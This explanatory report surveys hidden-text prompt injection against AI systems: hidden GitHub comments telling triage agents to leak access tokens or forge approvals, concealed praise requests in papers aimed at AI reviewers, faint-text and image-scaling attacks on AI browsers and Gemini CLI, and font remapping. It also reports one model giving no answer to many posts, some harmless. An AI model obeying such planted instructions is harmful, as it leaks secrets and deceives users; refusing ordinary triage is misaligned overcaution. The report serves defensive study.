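Even a model that treated all hidden text as ordinary words rather than commands could believe it. The text on the DeBank imitation included orders and a claim that the site was genuine. A model can refuse the orders but accept the claim. Koide and colleagues found that false descriptions worked better than orders against models that checked for phishing. Search engines dealt with hidden keywords by giving invisible text less weight or ignoring it, but the defences Search Engine Land describes are mostly designed to catch commands.

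## Hidden comments on GitHub that only agents read

Models should distrust text for being hidden only if hidden text is hostile fairly often. GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss their code, is a good place to check this, because anyone can hide text there and AI agents read much of it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million posts for hidden text addressed to AI. Only 2% of what they found was an attack, while two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents.

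### One bug report, two versions

A project on GitHub keeps its code and discussions in a repository. Anyone with an account can usually report a problem by opening an issue, or propose a code change by opening a pull request. The maintainers who run the project increasingly use agents to sort new issues, review pull requests and write code. These agents often have an access token, which works like a password and may let them change the repository.

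People write GitHub posts in Markdown, which can include HTML comments. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* explains that text in these comments won't appear on the displayed page. Unlike Saxton's assistants, most agents on GitHub get the raw Markdown, including the comments, so a maintainer's agent can read text that the maintainer doesn't see on the page.

In July 2026 someone opened an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It looked like an ordinary crash report on the page, but the raw text also contained a comment addressed to the agent that checks new issues for duplicates. In the comment, the attacker made up a maintenance mode and instructed the agent to copy its access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it. The comment named the agent's actual tool for running commands, so the attacker had evidently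 read the project's setup files.

### Looking for hidden text instead of known phrases

Nakibly and Babo used Khodayari and colleagues' method to search a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases, and were left with 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match a phrase and security reports that quoted attacks.

The researchers therefore looked for hidden text regardless of its wording. They collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They added about 48 million posts from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. These extended the search back to August 2025 and included comments. The researchers' software extracted the HTML comments and discarded the routine markers that known bots leave. About 4.9 million posts, or 3.4%, still had hidden text.

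The researchers used two OpenAI models to narrow these down to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 consisted entirely of text from the projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. The researchers excluded these to avoid attributing template text to contributors, then inspected the remaining 5,251 posts by hand and kept 2,281.

The second model had labelled 1,019 of the posts as attacks, but manual reviewers agreed about only 32 of them. They also found 11 more attacks among posts with a different label. In 101 cases, the supposed attack was a project giving orders to its own agents, so commanding language was not a reliable sign of hostility.

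The review couldn't recover anything the models had missed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model that did the first screening, was the only one to obey any attacks in a later test. The researchers had told it to treat the hidden text as data, but any hidden instruction that caused it to report nothing would be missing from the count.

### What the hidden text was for

| Use | Posts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
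| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | One agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | Review this code in Japanese |
| Restrict or identify agents | 345 (15%) | Don't edit the section reserved for humans |
| Attack | 43 (2%) | Reveal the project's access token |

This comes to about 16 posts per million, roughly twice the rate of affected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' web archive.

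Nakibly and Babo counted a post as an attack if it tried to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests. They excluded posts by people testing agents in their own repositories and clearly labelled tests that could do no harm. Security researchers may still have written some of the 43, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

The 43 attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million posts, but many were carefully aimed. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, eight to forge an agent's decision, and sixteen to get an agent to do something else for the attacker. Nearly half targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. When the researchers checked in November, 34 of the posts were still online with the hidden text intact. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, and only one targeted project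 had deleted the post.

Some of the friendly text also hid information from people. A pull request for pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a full plan for splitting up the work, labelled as invisible to human reviewers. The reviewers and their agents had different information about the same change, though nobody was trying to deceive the reviewers.

Nakibly and Babo also searched the READMEs, or introductory pages, of GitHub's two million most popular repositories and found invisible Unicode characters in 1,777 of them (0.09%), nearly always for ordinary reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling. Only one contained an instruction for visiting agents, written in tag characters, which asked them to praise one contributor's work. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs hid text for AI, 105 used HTML comments. These are easy to write and too common to attract attention, whereas GitHub (2025)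 now displays a warning on files with hidden Unicode text. The search of issues, pull requests and comments covered only HTML comments, so invisible characters could be more common in posts by outsiders than in READMEs.

### Agents leaving notes for each other

Several agents working on one project can repeat each other's work. In the aidevops project, an agent requests a task by posting a hidden claim containing a random code, its name and the time. It waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. In another project, Chained, a script reads a hidden label to find out which agent should handle an issue.

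*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much this kind of coordination can help, using simple simulated agents instead of language models. When 32 agents chose tasks freely, 78% of the work they completed repeated something another agent had already finished. Letting agents claim tasks, so that no two worked on the same one at once, reduced this only to 64%, because an agent could still redo a task after the claim ended. Adding a shared record of finished tasks eliminated the repetition. Real agents would give different numbers, but they also need a way to find out what the others have done.

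Between June and September 2026, hidden coordination rose from 1.9 to 10.1 posts per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing it rose from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small, and five of them account for more than half of the posts. The real total is probably much higher, because agents often coordinate in comments, and GH Archive has only a small sample of comments.

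Forty-seven of the markers, in ten projects, record an approval, a change that is ready to merge, or a skipped check. If an agent acts on such a marker without checking who posted it, a stranger could copy the marker to get a change approved. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the projects' software checks who posted a marker, and they found no attack that copied a real one. One attacker came fairly close with a hidden note in a Microsoft repository, which claimed that the issue had already been reviewed and told the sorting agent to let it through, but the attacker had made up the note's format.

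### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted, and could ask to run commands, read files, add labels or post comments. The tools were fake, so the researchers could record each request without carrying it out. They also gave every model the same posts with the HTML comments removed.

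| Model | Obeyed | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Four models never followed the hidden instructions. Luna followed them in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), though only partly in one. It did so in half of the attempts to forge a decision and in four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Luna's results matter because a small, fast model like Luna is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

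Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to about half of the posts, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue unsorted. Opus still refused six of the posts after the hidden comments were removed, so something in the visible text must have triggered those refusals.

Each model gave only one response per post, so the experiment could test only the first step of a longer attack. Fake tools can also make an attack look harmless. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in real GitHub workflows for *GitInject* and found that three simulators missed 71% to 100% of the successful ones. This problem affects Nakibly and Babo's test less because they counted what a model asked to do, regardless of what the tool returned.

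### What removing comments costs

None of the models carried out an injected action once the comments were gone. This was almost guaranteed, because the models no longer saw the instruction and the researchers didn't count any action that a model also took without it. The result confirms that the hidden text caused Luna's eight failures, but it doesn't show how models respond to visible instructions.

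A filter removes hidden content, such as HTML comments, from posts before GitHub's own coding agent receives them, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. GitHub (2025) also added a filter for invisible characters and unsafe HTML to the software that connects other AI assistants to its site.

A filter that removes every comment also removes every legitimate hidden instruction. A reviewing agent no longer learns which language to use, and an agent looking for work can't see that another has claimed the task. Some coordination might survive, because ordinary programs rather than models read 533 of the 1,519 coordination markers, and those programs could still get the raw text. Few of the hidden instructions need to be secret, so projects could move them into visible text or a settings file, though that would take some work.

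### Checking who wrote the text

Hidden text on GitHub is weak evidence of an attack. Only about one in 114,000 posts with hidden text was an attack, and even among those addressed to AI, only one in 53 was. A filter that treated all hidden text as hostile would therefore nearly always be wrong. Nakibly and Babo didn't count attacks in visible text, so their results can't show whether hidden text is more dangerous.

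The author's standing in the project is more useful. Owners, members, collaborators and project leads wrote 94% of the coordination text. Of the 30 attacks that didn't come from a repository owner's account, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and the other came from an account that no longer exists. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own people and bots write. Outsiders have no authority to give the project's agents orders, though most of them mean no harm.

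A marker alone can't show that its author has any authority, because anyone can type the same characters. Hiding it doesn't help, since anyone can view the raw text. The random code in an aidevops claim distinguishes one claim from another, but a stranger can make up a code too. An agent needs evidence that an impostor can't type, such as GitHub's record of which account posted the text. A digital signature would also work, because only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one for a new message. According to GitHub's *Application card*, its coding agent signs the code changes it makes, and GitHub marks them as "Verified". Sarkar's coordination system can also sign its entries. An agent that receives only the words of a thread has neither kind of evidence.

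GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that screens content using its author's account records. Maintainers set how trusted an author must be, and the software withholds anything from authors below that level before it reaches the model. A maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a label or a thumbs-up. The filter ignores wording, so rephrasing an attack doesn't help, but an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account would still get through.

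A person's standing to instruct an agent also depends on whose agent it is. Thirteen of the 43 attacks came from the repository owner's account. Eleven were copies of one issue, which told any agent that took on the work to star all of the owner's repositories first. The owner had the right to instruct the project's agents, but these requests targeted other people's agents.

An account can also post text that someone else wrote. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small game bot, has a coding agent build features that players request, and the bot posts those requests as issues. One player asked for a new command and added, in hidden text, that it should secretly give that player a million points. A rule to trust the project's own bots might have let the hidden request through.

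Agents that sort new issues have to read text written by strangers. Maintainers could approve each post before an agent reads it, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that anyone whose post they hold back loses the automated service. Nakibly and Babo instead recommend limiting the damage by giving such an agent no secrets and only the permissions it needs to read issues and add labels.

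## Hidden text in academic papers and other PDF documents

GitHub records which account posted each comment, but a PDF has no such record for each piece of text inside it. If an academic paper contains a hidden instruction to its reviewers, a reader may have no way of knowing who put it there.

### How a PDF stores text

A PDF is mostly a list of drawing commands. A typical sequence selects a font, a size and a colour, moves to a position on the page, and draws some characters. A program that extracts the text collects the characters and usually discards the rest. This lets people search a paper, copy a passage or listen to it with a screen reader, but it also means the extracted text can include words that aren't visible on the page.

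*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists the main ways to hide text in a PDF. Most of them also work on web pages, including white, tiny or transparent letters and text underneath an image. Others depend on features of the PDF format. In text rendering mode 3, the software neither fills nor outlines the letters, so they take up space on the page but are invisible. Scanning software uses this mode to lay searchable text over the image of a page. An author can also put text in a layer that is switched off, or outside the CropBox (the part of the page that a PDF reader displays) or the MediaBox (the whole sheet).

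Extraction programs differ in which hidden text they extract. The common tool pdftotext skips switched-off layers and anything outside the MediaBox, but Murray found that ChatGPT could read both. So a developer can't find out what a model receives by running a different extractor on the same file.

### Preprints that asked for praise

Journals and conferences have other researchers review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers now give the paper to a chatbot to assess. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries.

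Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of the figures. Many of the instructions were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other. Lin expects there were more such papers, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they sent for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

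One author planned to withdraw their paper. Smithsonian magazine reports that another, an anonymous professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the instruction as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I." This defense has some merit, since publishers such as Elsevier forbid reviewers to use AI at all. But Lin points out that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for instance by asking for a review of a different paper.

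An author interviewed by Philosophy News replied that a reviewer would notice such an obvious trap and work around it. A reviewer would probably notice a request for a risotto recipe, but a trap can be hard to spot without biasing the review. Murray found a preprint whose hidden text asked AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" and to change nothing else. The authors who asked for praise could have used a similar instruction instead.

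Lin's search in July 2025 found no published papers with hidden instructions, but some have appeared since. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper containing a hidden instruction. It also reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an instruction in a preprint by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The instruction was in a graph, in tiny letters exactly the same colour as the graph.

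Hidden text has also appeared in court filings. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais for using white text in a filing to tell AI how to assess the case, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026). Techdirt describes an American plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings and hid more after the first ones were discovered.

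### Conferences hide instructions of their own

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, now classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers of another conference, ICML, explains how ICML used such instructions in 2026 to catch reviewers who violated its policies on language models.

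One ICML policy let reviewers use language models to understand a paper and polish their writing, and a second banned the models completely. Nobody who strongly preferred the first policy was assigned to the second. The organisers then added hidden text to every submitted PDF, instructing any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

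The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Many of them had been designated to review in return for having their own work considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers had broken the agreement.

The organisers expected to catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer. A later survey suggests that they missed many others. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents who had worked under the ban admitted using a model. The survey had 1,486 respondents at a conference with over 17,000 reviewers, so it may not be representative. Some respondents may also have broken the ban in ways the trap couldn't detect, such as by asking a model to explain an equation.

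ICML's trap is also unusually good evidence of how models treat hidden text. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That is far more often than the stronger models followed the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, probably because ICML's request seemed as harmless as the reminder Aiersilan and colleagues hid in homework. But following it worked against the user, who may have had a paper rejected as a result.

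NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later the same year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw some of the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word file, as he sometimes does before reviewing. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second one. Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own.

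Auer argues that setting a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it. A separate objection is that these traps harm innocent authors, but organisers could largely prevent this by telling reviewers in advance that they might add hidden text. The NeurIPS committee replied individually to reviewers who noticed the text, and says that discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective. But ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people.

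### How far a hidden sentence moves a score

Li and colleagues tested how much authors could gain from hidden instructions. They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, first unaltered and then with a line at the top telling the model to give only a positive review. The researchers altered the font so that the line looked like a copyright notice to people. The table shows the effect on NeurIPS 2022 papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

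| Model | Papers originally below 8 | Of those, score rose | Of those, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 48.3% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 96.4% | 94.1% |

Newer models weren't always more resistant. The newest in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from May 2026, was one of the easiest to influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were much stricter reviewers to begin with, so a modest rise in score would rarely have taken a paper to 8. The column for any rise is therefore a fairer comparison, and it still shows a wide gap. Some of the rises for the two most resistant models may just be normal variation between reviews.

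In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction worked best when placed at the end of the paper, where it raised 91% of the low scores. Repeating it didn't reliably help, and its wording mattered more than its position.

In an informal test, Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review. This suggests that a model may follow hidden text mainly when the user hasn't specified the tone of the review.

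The effect also varies between papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems on 50 rejected papers containing manipulations that human reviewers wouldn't see. Its own system had the smallest average change in score, but the standard deviation was 2.46 points on one measure, so the change for a particular paper could be far from the average.

Warning a model about hidden instructions can have side effects. In an example from *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), DeepSeek-Chat gave a paper 8 without hidden text and 10 with it. When the researchers told the model to look for injected instructions, it found them and gave the paper 6. The researchers count this as a success, but a score two points below the original suggests that the model may have penalized the paper for the hidden text, or that the new prompt made it stricter in general. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*,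 instead trained one model to write increasingly effective hidden prompts and another to give consistent reviews with or without them. The second model became more resistant to hidden prompts and ranked papers more consistently under attack.

None of this would stop an author from using visible text to sway an AI reviewer. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. Because the changes look like ordinary editing, the author doesn't need to hide them.

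### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a hidden addition that was neither an obvious attack nor an attempt to win praise. The experiment used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained:

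- a request for the AI to identify its provider and version
- a request involving a cryptographic signature
- an instruction borrowed from the film *The Shining*
- two of the visible questions in reverse order
- a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, with a request to show all the steps

Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly giving 3 and 8.

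Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote that the problem wasn't part of the visible quiz and that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions. Neither followed the requests for a signature or the film quotation, and neither visibly identified itself. The experiment had only one run for each assistant and version, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

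What the assistants should have done about the sixth problem is less clear than what they should have done about the signature. By asking for a complete answer sheet, the user had let the document determine which problems to solve. Apart from being invisible to the user, the sixth problem was just like the other five and came in the same file, so a rule against obeying commands in documents wouldn't have excluded it.

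The problem's invisibility should have affected the response, because it was good evidence that the user didn't want an answer to it. A teacher who had looked at the quiz would expect answers to five problems and a challenge, and an extra answer would puzzle anyone using the sheet. A student who handed in that answer would reveal that a machine had done the work. The invisibility wasn't good evidence of an attack, since the problem could have been left over from an earlier draft.

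The best response was probably to solve the visible problems, mention the hidden one, and offer to solve it too. Both assistants came fairly close, because they told the user about the hidden problem, and an unwanted quadratic is easy to delete. Acting before telling the user would be much worse if the hidden text added an item to an order that an agent was about to pay for.

A rule to ignore all invisible text would fail on scanned documents, where the invisible layer may be the only text a program can extract. That layer normally matches the picture of the page, so a mismatch between the two is a more useful warning sign than invisibility alone.

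### Comparing the file with the page

Software can look for hidden text in a PDF by turning each page into an image, reading the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and comparing the result with the text stored in the file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026) recommends this for checking documents in bulk. The method works however the text was hidden, because white, covered and off-page words are all missing from the image.

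OCR makes mistakes, however, so a program that reported every difference would raise constant false alarms. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, starts by searching the stored text for wording similar to ten stock phrases, such as a request to recommend a paper. When it finds a match, it runs OCR on a picture of the smallest area around that block of text. It then lists the words that are in the file but not in the picture, and raises an alarm only if they overlap with the suspicious wording.

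PhantomLint detected the hidden prompts in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods and in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, most of them CVs and preprints. It did not flag any of six documents with visible prompts. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it flagged three (0.092%), all false positives caused by OCR errors. Checking each paper took an average of 68 seconds on a 2021 laptop.

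The low false-positive rate is impressive, but the perfect detection rate is less so, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for familiar phrases, several of which are also on PhantomLint's list. With its default settings, the tool would probably miss Howard's sixth problem. An ordinary algebra question resembles none of the listed phrases, so PhantomLint would never make the comparison that could reveal the extra words. It would also miss the two reversed questions, because it checks only for missing words.

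### Harmless twins for the detector

For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs to test detectors of hidden instructions. They started from 4,983 base documents, including invoices, worksheets and memos. A third of the PDFs contained hidden instructions in invisible, tiny, white or faint letters, placed off the page, near the margins or within the page. They also made harmless variants of the same documents, to try to stop a detector from succeeding just by recognising a template or noticing that someone had altered the file.

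They compared detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of injected files that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Information it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | Preset warning signs | 0.623 |
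| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | Text and PDF structure | 0.960 |

PromptGuard, a detector made by Meta, caught only 25.2% of the injected files from their text alone. The hybrid caught 971 of 973. Another text-only model got a perfect score, but the researchers discounted it because the model relied partly on markers that the benchmark's own software had put around the hidden instructions. A detector that depends on those markers would fail on a real attacker's file, which wouldn't contain them.

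The hybrid also wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, a conference with 24,000 submissions would have to investigate about 960 harmless papers, compared with 22 at PhantomLint's rate. The two rates come from tests on very different documents, though, and CrackedPDFs included harmless files meant to be confusing.

The hybrid did worst on instructions disguised as acrostics, a type of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. Given an injected file and its harmless counterpart, it rated the injected one as more suspicious only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark also has no scanned documents, long papers or attackers who adapt to the detector, so the score of 0.960 may not hold for the papers submitted to a journal.

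A system that doesn't need the text layer could discard it and give the model only what OCR reads from the image of each page. That would remove most hidden text without having to detect it, though OCR would make some errors in small print and unusual letters. OCR can also sometimes read text that people can't. The OCR program Murray used recognised letters almost identical in shade to the white background, and PhantomLint has to blur faint areas of the image to avoid classifying such text as visible.

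## Agents that read screenshots, and fonts that mislead text extraction

A model that receives only a picture of a page can't read an HTML comment, a header or a block with display:none, because the browser never draws them. Using screenshots therefore protects a model from text hidden in these ways, but not from anything in the picture that the model can read and a person can't.

### How a model reads a picture

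Processing a full-size screenshot often takes a lot of compute, so other software may shrink it first. The model then divides the image into small patches and converts them into visual tokens (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *MIRAGE*). These enter the attention calculation together with the tokens of the user's request.

Models and people differ in what text they can read on a screen. A model receives a screenshot's pixels as numbers, so its input includes slight colour differences that the eye would miss. But the model has only the pixels left after the screenshot is shrunk, while a person can zoom in or lean closer to read small letters.

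In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested the effect of letter size. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on white, 1,024 pixels square, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The table shows how often the models complied at some of the 12 letter sizes, and when they received the request as ordinary text.

| Model | 6 pixels | 8 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | Ordinary text |
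|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 23.9% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

The models seem to start reading reliably at about 8 to 10 pixels. But the experiment measured compliance, and a model can read a request and refuse it. That may be why GPT-4o complied much less often with images than with text, even when the letters were large.

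Halving the contrast of 20-pixel text made little difference. Heavy blurring reduced Claude's compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved compliance for both models, though a person could still read it easily. People can also easily read black text at half contrast, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to text that people can't see.

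*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tried to hide instructions from people by shrinking the text or bringing its colour closer to the background. Smaller text was harder for people to notice, but the model often failed to read it. Text that blended into the background didn't work consistently either. An attacker needs text that people won't notice but the model can still read, and the range of sizes and colours that allows this may be narrow.

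Models can also miss text that people can read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found that when one piece of text lay on top of another, models read only one, although people could make out both.

The appearance of text can also affect how a model interprets it. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four small open models pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism. Colouring the positive words green or blue raised one model's average rating by up to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. The colours hardly affected two of the other models. In a separate test, fainter text made models rely more on whatever words stood out. So emphasis such as colour, which plain text lacks, can sway a model that reads screenshots, much as it sways people.

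### Faint text in an AI browser

Brave, which makes a web browser with its own AI assistant, has tested several competitors. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions on a page in faint light-blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and followed the instructions, using the browser's tools.

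Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used OCR to extract the text, but they couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, the language model may not have had to read the faint letters itself. OCR software can read faint text very well, as Murray found with nearly white letters in PDFs. Comet then passed the extracted text to the model without separating it from the user's question, so the page's words looked like part of the request.

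Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Brave's timeline doesn't record a fix. Perplexity had fixed an earlier flaw that Brave reported in August, according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. On October 22, Perplexity's security team acknowledged in a blog post that malicious prompt injection remained unsolved.

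Brave gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how reliable the attack was. But the attack shows that an agent using a screenshot instead of HTML can still read white-on-white text and similar hidden text if its software can detect small differences in colour.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

An attacker can also write text that is barely visible in the original image. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes pictures it made that looked harmless at full size but displayed an instruction once software had shrunk them.

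The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can use them to spell out a message. Those pixels are scattered among many others in the full-size image, so the message appears only after shrinking. Better methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can still focus on altering those. The attacker has to know which method a system uses, which Trail of Bits worked out by sending test patterns and examining the results.

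The attack worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Gemini CLI, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture, and the hidden instruction made it email the user's calendar data to the attacker. Gemini CLI didn't show the user the shrunken image that the model received, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size image instead.

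According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary on an investment site, Google replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its default configuration because the user had to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of Zapier, an outside service that connected Gemini CLI to the calendar and email. That configuration approved every tool call without asking. Both accounts can be true, since one company's default can switch off another's safeguard. But Google's reply addresses only the data theft. A model that asked permission before sending the email would still have received text that the user couldn't see. Trail of Bits reports no response from Genspark.

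Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or else showing users exactly what the model will receive. It considers it more important to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a later Black Hat Europe talk, extends the idea to changes that software makes to audio.

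Later researchers automated the attack. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusted an image according to the target model's responses and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how far an image must be shrunk before the effect appears. They generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as leaves and woven cloth, each with an instruction worked into it. They counted an attack as successful if a model didn't report the instruction in the original 512-by-512-pixel image but did report it after the image was shrunk. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

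| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

An agent can't do much with a web page shrunk to 64 pixels across, because the ordinary text would be unreadable. The high rate therefore applies more to thumbnails and heavily compressed images than to full-page screenshots. Zhao and colleagues also defined success by what the models reported, and didn't test whether people could see the instructions in the original pictures.

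They then put the pictures on web pages for two agents to visit. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases (baseline 37.3%) but took a related action in only 4.0% (baseline 2.3%). GPT-4o also noticed the instruction much more often than it acted, in 30.3% of cases compared with 3.7%.

Blurring or recompressing the pictures beforehand hardly helped. A more successful defence had a model read each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejected it if new text kept appearing in the smaller ones. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean images. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, the defence still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. But the model must read every image ten times, which would add a lot of computation for an agent that takes a new screenshot at each step.

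### Letters that display as other letters

Unlike the hiding methods described so far, a font can make one character look like another. It contains a table that matches each character to the shape drawn on screen, and anyone can edit that table so that a stored "3" appears as an "a". Web pages and PDFs can both supply their own fonts. A person reads the shapes, while a program that extracts the text collects the stored characters, so the two can get different text from the same line.

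This is harder to spot than white text because the line makes sense and is in plain view, in normal colours and at a normal size. A filter that looks for faint or tiny letters would miss it. Li and colleagues disguised their instruction to AI reviewers this way.

In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid instructions this way in web pages and PDFs, then had models read them. Some instructions were meant to change what the models said about a company's slogan, and others what they said about politics.

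| Instruction | Success in HTML | Success in PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 46.67% | 70.00% |
| Political view | 20.00% | 63.33% |

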